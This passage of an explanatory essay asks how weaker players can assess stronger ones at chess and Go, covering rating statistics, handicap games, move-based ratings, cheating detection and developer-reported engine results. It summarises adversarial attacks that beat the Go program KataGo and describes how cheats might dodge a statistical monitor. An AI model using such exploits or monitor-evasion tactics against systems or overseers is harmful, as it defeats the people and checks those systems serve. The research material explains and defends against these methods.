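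They also found another trick, this time against KataGo's December 2023 network. KataGo gave away two stones where it could normally take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position made the recapture illegal. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, though it did worse when KataGo searched more.

The repairs did make attacks harder. The new attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round defender at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to answer them. But the defender also had to withstand attacks it had not met, and the new attacker needed less than 5% of the computing that had gone into the defender.

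These win rates are dated, because the newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked is from May 2024. It is not known whether a KataGo network from 2026 could withstand a freshly trained attacker. Beating the old attackers would not be enough, because Tseng and colleagues require that nobody be able to make the program commit a losing blunder that a human would avoid. None of the three repairs met that standard.

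### What a rating averages over

A rating summarises results in the games a player has actually played, and those games contain some positions far more often than others. Suppose that KataGo scores 0.99 against strong humans in ordinary games but only 0.03 once a dangerous ring appears, and that such rings appear in one game in 10,000. Its average score is

0.9999 × 0.99 + 0.0001 × 0.03 ≈ 0.9899.

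The weakness lowers the player's rating by less than two points, but an opponent who can produce the ring in every game holds the player to 0.03. These figures are invented, but the real weakness was similarly hard to notice. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before they did.

Researchers measure this weakness as exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent would score against a player than against a perfect player. If the two sides take each colour equally often, no opponent can average more than half a point a game against a perfect player. An attacker that scores 0.97 against KataGo therefore shows that KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.47. The true figure could be higher because a better attacker might exist, and a high rating doesn't put a useful upper limit on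 exploitability.

A spectator can therefore trust KataGo's verdict on a typical professional game, where the players are trying to win by normal means and dangerous rings are rare. He has less reason to trust it when one player has made a string of bad-looking moves to reach a rare position. Such moves are usually bad against KataGo. But if the player chose them because he knows how it responds, KataGo's record against everyone else is a poor guide to what happens next.

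The same caution applies to the master, though probably with less force. Wang and colleagues attacked a fixed program that could not learn from its defeats, so the trick kept working. A human master who lost a ring once would watch for the same trick in later games. He may still be much weaker in some positions than you would expect from his rating, especially if his opponent has prepared them in advance.

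Even an amateur spectator who knows nothing about an opponent's preparation can sometimes tell that KataGo is wrong by counting empty points. If KataGo's ring of stones has only one empty point left beside it and the attacker is about to fill that point, the ring is lost, however high KataGo's estimated chance of winning.

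## How can a weaker player measure a much stronger one?

In Yudkowsky's *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, Humman attributes his loss to the International Master, Mr. Assi, to luck, because he thinks he could not have foreseen the capture of his last rook. Humman believes "top-tier" players like himself already know every important idea in chess. He says a truly better player would need "some sort of miracle move" that he did not know was possible.

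### What Humman could have learned

One loss could not have taught him much. Suppose he had thought it equally likely that he scores 40% against Assi, as he claimed, or that he is 800 points weaker and scores about 1%. Leaving draws aside, he would lose 60% of games in the first case and 99% in the second. After one loss he should be 62% confident of the 800-point gap, and after five straight losses about 92%.

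He had better evidence than his own game, because Assi won every game he played against people in town. Humman answers that most of them were not very good. That is a fair objection, since an International Master and a much weaker expert would both beat beginners nearly every time. But the town also had Mr. Neumann, who, according to a young woman named Tessa, kept beating Humman until Humman refused to play him. If Assi had beaten Neumann, that would have been much better evidence of his strength than ten wins against beginners.

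Humman notices that Assi replied instantly while editing an essay and playing two other people. He treats this as a separate skill that matters only when time is short. But Assi won in a small fraction of the time Humman took, so Assi would presumably have won even more easily if he had concentrated.

Humman also wrongly thinks that a single loss refutes the whole idea of ratings. He usually beats a Mr. Chimzee, but lost to him the week before after sleeping badly. Tessa replies that when all such factors are added up, he beats Chimzee 75% of the time. At that rate, he should expect to lose one game in four.

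Assi suggested that Humman play online or against machines to find out where he stood. A program with adjustable strength lets a player raise the level until he wins about half his games. Humman would have to trust that the program's levels match human ratings, but he would not have to understand any of its moves.

### Is there such a thing as a better move?

Tessa explains rating differences to Humman by asking him to imagine an arrow for every possible position, showing whose likely move is better, his or Neumann's, and by how much. She says about 90% of the arrows point in Neumann's favour, and that this is why ratings predict results.

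One reader called this explanation "bogus" because it assumes that one move can be better than another regardless of the opponent. Zermelo's theorem justifies that assumption for soundness, but another reader noticed that the theorem doesn't fit well with arrows of different lengths. A position can only be won, drawn or lost, so the arrow between two players has no length whenever both would choose sound moves. To give it a length, Tessa would need a finer measure, such as how often each move leads to a win in practice, which depends on who is playing.

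A 2020 paper by Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind compares real games to a spinning top. Height stands for skill, and players higher up generally beat players lower down. Width stands for the variety of styles at one skill level, where A may beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. The top narrows as play approaches perfection, so these cycles matter less there.

On this picture, Humman is right that styles matter but wrong about where they matter. Someone replied that he is nowhere near the tip, and that between two players picked at random, the difference in skill will be much larger than any difference in style. Styles should matter mainly among players selected for being equally strong, such as the world's elite.

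Another reader complained that the story gets the chess wrong. Castling early is standard advice for beginners, so an experienced club player is unlikely to mistake it for an error, as Humman does. The reader thought this mattered in a story about people who misjudge how far the range of skill extends. It does make Humman less believable as a club player, but his reasoning about luck and ratings would be just as bad if Assi had played a more unusual move.

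### Why losing teaches so little

Humman's single game would have taught him more if the players had been closer in strength. Write p for the weaker player's expected score. By the Elo formula, each extra point of rating gap lowers p by about p(1 − p)/174. If there are no draws, the result of one game varies around p with variance p(1 − p). Statisticians measure the information a game gives about the gap by squaring the first quantity and dividing by the second, which gives

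information per game = p(1 − p) / 174².

This is largest when p is one half and shrinks towards zero as the result becomes more certain. After N games, the typical error in the estimated gap is 174 / √(N p(1 − p)) points, as listed in the fourth column of this table.

| Rating gap | Weaker player's expected score | Information per game, compared with an even game | Games needed for a typical error of 50 points | Chance of losing 100 games in a row |
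|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 48 | practically zero |
| 400 | 0.09 | 1/3 | 146 | 0.00007 |
| 800 | 0.01 | 1/25 | 1,230 | 0.37 |
| 1,200 | 0.001 | 1/250 | 12,100 | 0.90 |

Suppose a player has lost 100 games in a row and wants to know whether his opponent is 800 or 1,200 points stronger. The probability of losing all 100 games is 0.90 if the gap is 1,200 points and 0.37 if it is 800, so the losses favour the wider gap by only about 2.4 to 1. An opponent who could never lose to him would be just 1.1 times as likely to produce this record as one who is 1,200 points stronger.

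The losses do set a minimum for the gap. If it were less than about 600 points, he would have had at least a 95% chance of winning one of the hundred games. Every further 400 points takes ten times as many games, so he would have to lose 1,000 in a row to raise the minimum to about 1,000 points, and no number of losses would give him a maximum.

Draws help a little. If the weaker player scored only through draws at a rating gap of 800, each game would give roughly twice as much information, which is still not much.

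A weaker player could learn a lot from a single win, but only if he earned it. Suppose a perfect player loses one game in 200 because his internet connection fails. His opponents will score 0.005 against him however weak they are, and the Elo formula will convert that score into a gap of about 920 points. When the gap is this large, most of the weaker player's wins may come from such accidents rather than from his play.

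### Players in between

A player who would lose almost every game to the master can instead measure himself against somebody a little stronger, who measures himself against somebody stronger still. As Tessa explains to Humman, the basic idea is that if one player usually beats a second, and the second usually beats a third, the first will probably beat the third.

The number of games saved by using intermediate players grows quickly with the gap. Measuring a 1,200-point gap to within about 50 points by direct play takes about 12,100 games. With two players spaced evenly in between, the three 400-point steps take about 1,310 games in total. For a 1,600-point gap, three players in between cut the total from about 121,000 games to about 2,340. Adding more players does not always help, because each step adds its own error. An 800-point gap takes about 580 games with one player halfway, but about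 1,060 with three players in between.

The weaker player does not have to play most of these games himself. Club players play experts, experts play masters, and a rating system combines all their results. The club player at the weekend tournament can therefore look up how far he is rated below the master, 600 points, without having played him before.

To use that number, he has to trust that the other games were genuine and that differences in strength add up. The second assumption, which the Elo formula relies on, is stronger than Tessa's. If A scores 0.76 against B, and B scores 0.76 against C, the odds are about 3.2 to one in each pairing. The formula multiplies these odds to get about ten to one, which gives A a predicted score of 0.91 against C. A might beat C more often than not, as Tessa would expect, and still score only 0.80. More games between A and B or between B and C would not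 correct this kind of error.

The chain can also rank players in the wrong order. A program trained to attack KataGo beat it 97% of the time, but an amateur who beat that program would be wrong to conclude that he was stronger than KataGo. A weaker player can guard against this by using several chains through different opponents. If their results differ widely, at least one chain probably includes an unusual matchup.

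Ratings from separate groups of players are comparable only if enough games connect the groups. *Chess Research and Public Interests* (Regan, 2026) lists the engine Stockfish 16 at 3544 and puts world championship calibre at 2800. If both numbers were on one scale, a 2800 player would average about 1.4 points in a hundred games against Stockfish. But engines get their ratings mostly by playing each other, so the gap depends heavily on the few games between engines and people.

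### Games with a handicap

A handicap can bring two very unequal players close to an even score without using players of intermediate strength. In chess, the stronger player traditionally gives "odds" by starting without one or more pieces, such as the queen in "queen odds".

The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, rated about 2400, has estimated that he breaks even at knight odds with students rated around 1800. The master and the club player at the weekend tournament have the same ratings. Twenty games at knight odds would therefore let the club player estimate the rating gap to within about 80 points, while he would need about 170 ordinary games to do as well. But he would have to know in advance that the knight was worth 600 points to him.

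A knight is worth more rating points when the players are stronger. Kaufman puts it at about 1,000 points when the weaker side is near International Master strength, and at perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old. A child who is a knight ahead will probably lose a piece or two anyway, while an International Master will usually keep the extra knight and win.

Leela Chess Zero, a free chess engine, has produced the largest collection of such games. Several people outside the main Leela project trained versions of the engine to play with missing pieces, and these bots play on Lichess, a free chess site. The forum thread *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* counts 698,000 games at queen odds, 95,000 at rook odds, 89,000 at knight odds, and 105,000 in which the bot started without two or more pieces.

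Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a contest in which Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to make a winning score against the bot over 30 consecutive games. The bot played without its queen, and its opponent played without one knight. At first, each player had three minutes for the whole game, or a similar limit. After 300 games the bot was scoring over 86% against strong players, which corresponds to a rating lead of about 315 points. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move.

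International Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games against the bot at the slower speed. From the scores and the players' ratings, he calculated that the bot had performed like a player with a FIDE classical rating of about 2614, or a blitz rating of 2582. Only grandmaster Jeffery Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating is over 2700, beat the bot overall, 20 to 14. That score corresponds to a rating lead of about 60 points, but the typical error over 34 games is also about 60 points. The next best player, Felix Xie, lost 25 to 32.

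Scores in this range make each game informative. If the same players had met Leela with all its pieces, they would have lost nearly every game and learned only that the gap was large. The 2614 rating applies only to Leela playing without a queen, against opponents without a knight, at one speed. The bot did over a hundred points better at the faster time limits, though most of the slower games came after the players had practised.

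Estimating Leela's full strength from that figure requires knowing how many rating points an engine at this level loses by playing without its queen. Human games could supply that number if enough people of known ratings played each other at the same odds. In *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, Gillen (2025) found no way to collect such games.

A weaker player can rank two stronger ones without any conversion. If he breaks even against one with an extra knight and against the other only with an extra rook, the second is probably better at giving odds. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) set up a ladder of such handicaps, from one missing knight to a missing queen and two rooks. Only games at four fixed time limits count, because scores at different speeds can't be compared.

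Even the order of the steps is uncertain. On Shannon's scale, playing without two knights is a six-point handicap, and so is playing without a queen against an opponent who is missing a knight. Kaufman thinks the two missing knights are a slightly larger handicap, yet the two-knight bot did almost as well as the queen-for-knight bot. He attributes this to their neural networks: the two-knight bot's was trained for those odds, while the queen-for-knight bot used one trained for rook odds.

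A handicap match partly tests how well a player sets traps. A player who starts a queen down is lost against perfect replies, so he needs moves that people tend to answer badly. The odds bots trained against programs that imitate human players. One commenter under Gillen's post, who was not certain of the facts, said that until recently the bot played worse if it searched too far ahead, because it found the refutations of its own best tricks. An engine that assumes perfect replies could therefore be stronger in normal games but do worse at queen odds.

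The people who choose to play also distort the results. Gillen sorted the games by the humans' Lichess ratings and estimated the rating at which a person would win half the time, but guessed that these estimates were a couple of hundred points too high for Leela. People who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, while those who keep losing play on. Many copy the bot's speed and play worse than usual, and some resign early because they know it will accept a rematch. In one group, a single user had played more than a thousand games.

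People can also get better at playing against a handicapped opponent while their ordinary rating stays the same. One reader, with a Lichess blitz rating of about 2470, played some 70 games at queen odds until he was winning more than half. Xiong also credited his practice against the full queen-odds bots. According to another commenter, the bots have improved by hundreds of points in about a year, so an old score may come from games against a much weaker program.

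A beginner can still learn something useful by playing with a handicap. Someone who had played about 15 ordinary chess games in his life tried the Leela bot with both its bishops and both its knights missing. He played nine times, got one stalemate, and finally won after about 40 minutes in all. He learned little about Leela's rating, but he now knows roughly how large a handicap he needs to have a chance, which he couldn't have learned by losing ordinary games.

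Anyone who uses a handicap to measure strength has to trust that the stronger player is trying. Assi let the town's children take a piece or two from him, and a spectator who read those games as handicap matches would have underrated him. In Go, Pelrine gave KataGo nine extra stones and still won, but he used the ring attack. Someone who knew only the score would have concluded that he was vastly stronger than the program.

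### Scoring the moves

The methods described so far use one result per game. *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* (Regan, 2012) proposes judging the decisions within each game instead. A professional may play only 50 games in a year, but if each contains 30 decisions worth examining, they provide 1,500 observations.

Regan and Haworth (2011) give other reasons for doing this. A player can win because his opponent blunders, and ratings can drift as people enter and leave the rating pool. They therefore compare each move with an engine's evaluations. Regan is an International Master, but the method does not rely on his judgement of the moves.

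The method starts from a simple observation. The further the best move is ahead of the alternatives, the more likely a strong player is to find it. For each position, an engine gives every legal move a value in pawns. Let δ be the difference between the best move's value and another move's value. In one version of the model, set out by Regan (2024), in *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess*, the probability of choosing that other move is

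probability of the best move × exp(−(δ/s)^c).

The numbers s and c describe the player. A player with a low s notices small differences between moves, and one with a high c rarely plays a move much worse than the best. Regan gives two former world champions as examples, Anatoly Karpov for low s and Mikhail Tal for high c. The computer finds the values of s and c that best fit a player's moves, then looks up the Elo rating that usually goes with them.

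Suppose a position has three reasonable moves: the best, one that is a tenth of a pawn worse, and one that is a whole pawn worse. Suppose also that two players both have c = 0.5, with s = 0.1 for the stronger player and s = 0.3 for the weaker. These settings are invented for illustration.

| Move | Stronger player's chance of choosing it | Weaker player's chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 71% | 58% |
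| A tenth of a pawn worse | 26% | 33% |
| A pawn worse | 3% | 9% |

A single move is weak evidence of which of the two players made it, since both usually choose the best one. After a hundred such positions, perhaps three or four games, the moves would typically favour the right player by about 140 to 1, though luck could easily make that figure ten times higher or lower. The hundred straight losses favoured the right gap by only 2.4 to 1.

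Regan's model also gives confidence intervals for its predictions, which show how far chance alone might move a result. Their width depends mostly on the number of positions. If a player chooses the engine's top move 55% of the time in the long run, the percentage measured over a single game of 30 decisions will typically be off by about 9 points. Over 1,500 decisions, the typical error falls to about 1.3 points. A high score in one game is therefore weak evidence of strength.

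An interval of this kind accounts for chance variation in the player's moves, but not for the engine's errors in judging them. Analysing more games with the same engine will not reduce those errors. Decisions within a game are also related, because a player who has misunderstood the position may go wrong several times for the same reason. An interval that treats these decisions as independent will be too narrow.

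The method Regan and Haworth presented in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* requires an engine so far ahead of the best humans that it can serve as what the abstract calls a "relatively omniscient" guide. Today's engines probably come close enough for judging human players. But an engine's evaluation of a move can change as it searches further. Deep Blue switched to its bishop move in game 2 against Kasparov only at depth 11, so a program that stopped at depth 10 would have marked that move down. Regan's model partly accounts for this by tracking how the values change with depth.

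The weaker player also has to trust that the engine's standard for a good move suits the player being measured. Guid and Bratko warn in *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* that their articles do not address whether agreement with a computer is a suitable measure of chess ability in general. A master who complicates a lost position to confuse his opponent may score badly even though that was the right choice. Assi might also have scored worse than he deserved, because he ignored many of Humman's weaknesses to prolong the game.

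Still, Humman could have run his one game through an engine to see how much worse each of his moves was than the engine's best move. He would probably have found that he was losing long before he lost his last rook. He could also have checked whether Assi's early castling was a mistake. The engine would not have measured Assi's strength precisely, but it could have shown that luck had little to do with the result.

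The method is least useful for the strongest player. In 1997 no program was far enough ahead of Deep Blue to grade its moves, though ordinary engines can do so today. Only equally strong or weaker engines are available to grade the best current engine. If they rate one of its moves poorly, the move may be a mistake or their rating may be wrong, so anyone relying on them faces the same problem the club player had on move fourteen.

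### If every game stopped at move 15

Suppose every chess game had to stop after 15 moves and the players then had to agree on who was winning. A few games would end in checkmate before then, but in most the players would disagree. One might point to his extra pawn and the other to his attack, and both might be good reasons.

If judges awarded the disputed games, ratings would no longer settle who was better. Elo numbers could still be fitted to the verdicts, but a high rating would show only that a player knew what the judges liked. The same preferences would affect comparisons made through a chain of intermediate players, and a handicap match would show how much material the judges thought an attack was worth.

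Engines would not solve the problem either. People trust an engine's evaluations largely because engines win full games, and KataGo learned to evaluate positions from the results of its own games. An engine trained only on judges' verdicts at move 15 would reproduce the judges' beliefs.

The players would also get worse without knowing it. If an opening won White a piece by move 12 but let Black force checkmate on move 25 through a series of difficult moves, everybody would still count the position at move 15 as a win for White. Teachers would recommend the opening to White, Black players would learn to avoid it, and anyone who suspected it was bad for White would have no results to support them. A player who understood the danger would get a lower rating for acting on it. Two players who disagreed could only find out who was right by ignoring the rule and playing past move 15.

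## How can a reputation for strength be false?

A master's rating is evidence of his strength only if he chose his own moves, his opponents' ratings were accurate, and the record includes his losses as well as his wins. The record can look excellent even when one of these conditions fails. A club player can check most of them without understanding the moves.

### Borrowed moves

A player who secretly takes moves from an engine looks like any other strong player. He doesn't need special equipment. In the Los Angeles Times' *A top expert on chess cheating explains how AI has transformed human play* (2022), Kenneth Regan says that ordinary phone software can beat any human, including Magnus Carlsen.

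The grandmaster Igor Rausis reached a rating of nearly 2700 in his late fifties, when most players decline. In July 2019 a photograph showed him using a phone in a toilet at a tournament in Strasbourg, and FIDE banned him for six years. His rating correctly reflected his results, but he had help with some of them.

A cheat needs very little help. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) had two weakened copies of Stockfish, both rated 1500, play each other. Full-strength Stockfish analysed the game and could choose a few of White's moves. In one version, it chose the move whenever doing so would raise White's expected score by more than a fixed threshold, which was about a fifth of a point when it could help only once. In another, it also estimated whether a better opportunity would come later. Each reported average comes from a million games, so luck hardly affects it.

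| Assisted moves allowed | Score, random timing | Score, threshold | Score, looking ahead | Rating lead implied by the threshold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 7 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 112 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 202 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.84 | not tested | 285 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.91 | not tested | 396 |

One well-timed move helped more than five random ones, which brought White only to 0.585. The helper therefore has to follow the game live, which organisers can make harder by delaying the broadcast.

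These scores probably overstate what a human cheat would gain. Keren found that people rated about 1500 scored roughly 0.08 less than the engines did from equally promising positions. Subtracting that from 0.71 leaves 0.63, which still corresponds to a rating lead of about 90 points. The weakened engine also errs by picking inferior moves at random, unlike people. Keren did not test players of master strength.

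### What the statistics can detect

Regan's method of rating players by their moves can also test for cheating. The model starts from the player's official rating and gives a probability r, for each position, that someone of that strength would choose the engine's first choice. The test then compares the predicted number of matches with the real one. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, write the result as

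z = (observed matches − sum of r) / √(sum of r(1 − r)).

Suppose a player makes 270 decisions over nine games, and the model predicts that they will match the engine on half of them, or 135, with a standard deviation of about 8. Turk and Polson put the usual threshold for suspicion at around 4 standard deviations above the prediction, which here means about 168 matches, or 62%. An honest player would reach that by luck about once in 32,000 tests.

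A forced recapture has almost no effect on the z-score, because the model gives every player a near-certain chance of finding it. Decisions within a game also influence each other, so the slides for *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* lower the z-scores by 10 to 15%.

The test depends heavily on the official rating being right. If a fast-improving junior really matches the engine 55% of the time, but his old rating predicts 50%, he will reach 168 matches about once in 110 tests. Regan lists "pandemic lag", the delay in updating ratings after the pandemic, among the issues his work must address.

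Even with correct ratings, testing many players for cheating produces false alarms. In an example from *Predictive Modeling and Fraud Detection in Chess*, one player in 10,000 cheats. Testing 10,000 players catches the cheat but also flags about ten honest players who happened to play unusually well. Each of the eleven flagged players has only a 1-in-11 chance of being the cheat.

A threshold of 4 would flag about 0.3 honest players per 10,000. If one player in 10,000 cheated and the test always caught them, a flagged player would be guilty about 76% of the time. If the test caught only one cheat in five, that would fall to about 39%. A player with the same score is more likely to be guilty where cheating is more common. Keren reports that Chess.com closes about 100,000 accounts a month for breaking its fair-play rules.

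Independent evidence can settle whether a player cheated when his moves alone can't. Suppose that, before anyone analysed the games, an arbiter had noticed something about one of the eleven players that is a hundred times as common among cheats as among honest players. The odds that he was the cheat would shift from 10 to 1 against to 10 to 1 in favour. But an arbiter who started watching him because of his z-score might read guilt into ordinary behaviour.

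*Statistical evidence and cheating at chess* (StatsChat, 2013) points out that an innocent player can hardly defend himself without evidence of that kind. *Time* describes a video call in which Regan told a grandmaster that he either had cheated or was "a major, unprecedented exception" to the model. The grandmaster denied cheating but had no obvious way to prove his innocence. To avoid a rush to judgement, Regan's *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* (2022) separates a quick screening, which makes no formal statistical judgement, from the full test.

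People also misread winning streaks. In 2023 the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik publicly suggested that Hikaru Nakamura's score of 45½ out of 46 in online blitz was too improbable to have been achieved honestly. According to Turk and Polson, Chess.com produced nearly 2,000 reports on Nakamura's games and found no cheating. A player rated 400 points above his opponents is expected to score 91%. If he wins 91% of his games, he needs about 840 games on average to win 46 in a row. Anyone who plays thousands of games against weaker opponents should have such streaks.

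The test also misses cheats who take little help. Suppose a player takes one move per game from an engine, in positions where he would have found the engine's choice only 20% of the time. This adds an average of 0.8 engine matches per game, so after nine games his z is typically about 0.9. He would need about 190 games to reach 4. With three assisted moves per game, he would need about 21 games.

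A player who secretly takes engine help could also lower his total of engine-matching moves by playing weaker moves in easy positions. Regan's z-score adds up those matching moves regardless of where they occur, so Turk and Polson propose a monitor that also checks whether good moves cluster around hard positions. In their simulations of 40-game matches, with 40 player moves per game, the monitor caught almost nobody who took help on five or fewer moves per game. It caught 15% of those who took help on eight moves per game, 79% of those who took it on twelve, and all of those who took it on twenty.

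All these games were simulated, and the simulated cheats played well just after the position became difficult, which is the pattern the monitor is designed to detect. Real cheats may not play that way. The monitor has at most a 1% chance of flagging any given honest player, however often officials check, but officials who monitored 10,000 honest players might still flag up to 100 of them.

A better way to check a suspected player is to search him and then have him play again in a room where nobody can signal to him. If he can't repeat his results over enough games, his rating probably overstates how well he plays alone.

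### Relayed moves

A player can also borrow moves from his opponents. A novice plays two grandmasters at once, with Black against the first and White against the second. He waits for the first grandmaster's opening move and plays it on the second board. He then copies the second grandmaster's reply onto the first board and continues this way until both games end.

The grandmasters are really playing each other through the novice. If the first grandmaster scores x points (1, ½ or 0), the novice scores 1 − x against him and x against the second, so the novice's total is always one point out of two.

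A spectator at either board sees a novice playing evenly against a grandmaster. If both grandmasters are rated 2600, his scores alone imply that he is 2600 too. Analysing his moves would not expose him, because he copies them from the grandmaster at the other board. If he had an old rating of 1200, the moves would look far too good for him, but an unrated stranger has no earlier record to compare them with.

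Comparing the novice's two scoresheets exposes the trick at once, because they are identical. Even someone who saw only the results could become suspicious. If two equal players never drew, a pair of independent games would give each of them exactly one point half the time. The chance of ten such pairs in a row is about one in a thousand. An organiser can also prevent the trick by giving the novice the same colour in both games, since he then has no move to copy.

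The novice can never score more than half the points this way, but he can talk only about the game he won.

The same trick works against some proofs of identity. In the Fiat–Shamir scheme, a person proves that he knows a secret number by answering random challenges, without revealing it. In 1987, Yvo Desmedt, Claude Goutier and Samy Bengio described how criminals could abuse the scheme, in an attack that cryptographers call mafia fraud. A customer pays in a restaurant that the criminals run, while their accomplice buys jewellery across town. They pass the jeweller's challenges to the customer, who thinks he is paying for dinner, and send his answers back. The jeweller accepts the accomplice as the customer, although the criminals never learn the secret.

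The jeweller has good evidence that somebody who knows the secret answered him, but not that this person is in his shop. One defence is to time the replies. Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond, so a reply within one microsecond must come from no more than 150 metres away. Timing doesn't help in chess, where a player may think for twenty minutes, because the novice can let the clock run while waiting for the other grandmaster's move. The organiser has to keep the two games apart instead.

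### Ratings from a closed group

A player can choose every move himself and still have a misleading rating if his group rarely plays outsiders. The Elo formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone in the group would not change its predictions for games within the group, and those games could not reveal the error.

The way rating officials treat newcomers can inflate a player's rating. A common rule of thumb gives a newcomer a provisional rating 400 points below anyone he loses to, however badly he played. Suppose a player rated 2200 beats a beginner, who therefore starts at 1800, and then beats him again. The stronger player's expected score in the second game was only 0.91, so if the system adds 16 times the difference between his score and his expected score, he gains about 1.5 points. With a steady supply of beginners, he could reach 2700 after about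 345 such wins without anyone losing on purpose.

The best-known case is that of Claude Bloodgood, who organised chess in prison while serving a life sentence for murder in Virginia. He played a huge number of rated games, mostly against other inmates. In 1996 his US rating reached 2702, one of the highest in the country, though he had no comparable results against masters outside. Critics accused him of arranging games to raise his rating. Bloodgood denied this and said he had played the only opponents he could get. He had reportedly warned the US Chess Federation that closed groups inflate ratings. The federation later changed its rules.

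Anyone who looked up Bloodgood's rating would have found an official number, correctly calculated from his games. A list of his opponents would have been more informative. A few games against outsiders would also have shown whether his rating was far too high. Suppose a player rated 2700 in a closed group would be rated 2000 outside it, and he loses three games to outsiders rated 2300. Leaving draws aside, three losses are about 800 times as likely for a 2000 player as for a genuine 2700.

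### Strength reported by the developer

In December 2017, DeepMind announced that its program AlphaZero had learned chess by playing against itself and had then beaten Stockfish 8 in a 100-game match, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. That is 64 points out of 100, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 rating points. If two equal players drew that often, each player's score would typically be less than three points from 50, so AlphaZero's 14-point difference from 50 was not luck.

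Critics objected to the match conditions, which DeepMind had chosen. Tord Romstad, who helped create Stockfish, complained that each program had exactly one minute per move, although Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into deciding when it should spend more time on a move. He also said that this version was a year old and had far too little memory for the number of processors it was using. Stockfish had no opening book, and AlphaZero ran on Google's own specialised chips, so nobody could say what hardware would have made the match fair. Most of these choices probably weakened Stockfish.

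DeepMind published only ten of the games, all of them AlphaZero wins. Two equal programs that drew 70 games out of 100 would each win about 15, so either developer could pick out ten impressive wins. Readers could see from the ten games how well AlphaZero was able to play, but they couldn't judge its usual level.

DeepMind answered many of the objections in a fuller paper in *Science* a year later. In a match of 1,000 games, each side had three hours plus 15 seconds a move, and Stockfish had much more memory than before. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. That is a score of 0.57, or a lead of about 52 Elo points, roughly half the original figure. Slower games may explain part of the drop, because they tend to produce more draws. AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with an opening book. DeepMind released 210 games and an outline of the code, but not the trained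 program, so outsiders still could not run the match.

They could test the method, however. Volunteers used it to build Leela Chess Zero, and in May 2019 Leela beat Stockfish 53½ to 46½ in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship. Neither development team ran the event, and anyone could download all 100 games. The match showed that a program trained by self-play could compete with a current version of Stockfish under conditions its developers had not set. It did not prove that Leela was stronger, because the margin was small enough to be luck.

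Leela's success makes DeepMind's account much more believable, but it cannot confirm the exact scores from 2017 or 2018, because DeepMind's program never played in a public competition.

### What counts as independent confirmation

To confirm a claim of strength, someone other than the claimant has to establish who is choosing the moves. This means supervising a human player during the game, or fixing a program's version so that its developers cannot replace it or help it partway through.

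A player who claims to be strong should also not pick all his opponents, and enough of them should have ratings from games outside his circle. If the player is a program, opponents should also be free to prepare, because KataGo's weakness against rings of stones stayed hidden until researchers looked for ways to beat it.

A developer who plays ten matches and reports only the best one can give a false impression of strength even if every game in that match is genuine. The organiser should therefore announce the conditions beforehand, including the time limits, the hardware and the number of games, and then publish every result.

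A weaker player can check a reputation for strength without judging a move, but he needs to establish that the opponents were known, the tournaments were public, the results were published, and the player chose his own moves. Rausis met the first three conditions, but his rating was still misleading because he did not always choose his own moves. The club player can look up the events and opponents behind the 2400 rating of the master at the weekend tournament, but he has to rely on the arbiters for who chose the moves.

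A claim of strength may be true even without independent confirmation. AlphaZero was very probably stronger than Stockfish 8 in December 2017, but at the time the public had only DeepMind's own report and ten selected games as evidence.

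## What can you check about a move you could not have found?

A reputation for strength rests partly on other people's word, but a weaker player can sometimes check a claim about a single move himself. If a child had told the club player that rook to e8 was mate, he could have checked it and been as sure as if a world champion had told him. He can confirm many moves almost as easily once he is shown them, even if he could never have found them. For others he needs a computed table or a second strong player, and the evidence they provide is often weaker than proof.

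### Checking a forced win line by line

Suppose a coach announces a forced mate in 3 for White, and his pupil can't see it. The coach names White's first move, the pupil picks any legal reply, and the coach has to answer it. They continue until mate, then go back and try the next reply. To check the claim this way, the pupil only needs to know which moves are legal and how to recognise checkmate.

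In a mate in 3, Black moves twice before being mated. If Black has thirty legal replies each time, Shannon's figure for a typical position, the pupil has 30 × 30 = 900 lines to check. On the same assumption, a mate in n has 30^(n − 1) lines.

| Mate in | Lines if Black has 30 replies each turn | Lines if Black has 3 replies each turn |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 3 |
| 3 | 900 | 9 |
| 5 | 810,000 | 81 |
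| 10 | 2 × 10^13 | 19,683 |

Checking one line a second, the pupil would need fifteen minutes to verify the mate in 3 and about 600,000 years to verify the mate in 10.

Finding the mate takes far more work than checking it, because the finder also has to try White's other moves. For a mate in 3, that means 30^5 sequences, or about 24 million, compared with 900 for someone who has the coach's answers.

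The last column is closer to what happens when White keeps giving check, because the defender usually has only a few legal replies. A pupil may therefore find it easier to confirm a long series of checks than a short win that begins with a quiet move. He can also save time by working out what White threatens and trying only the replies that stop it, though he must be sure he has not overlooked one.

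A forced win fails if Black has a single good reply. If one of the 900 lines fails and the pupil tries thirty at random, he has a 1-in-30 chance of finding it. He would do much better with help from a strong player who wanted to prove the coach wrong and could point to the failing line.

If a pupil works through every line after a move and each one ends in mate, the pupil has proved the move sound. A pawn push that forces nothing anyone can see is harder to check, because its lines end in positions that somebody has to judge.

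### Tables that work backwards from mate

When only a few pieces remain, a computer can work out the result of every line of play in advance. Chess Programming Wiki's *Endgame Tablebases* explains that a table gives every possible placement of the pieces its own index number, which locates that position's entry in the file.

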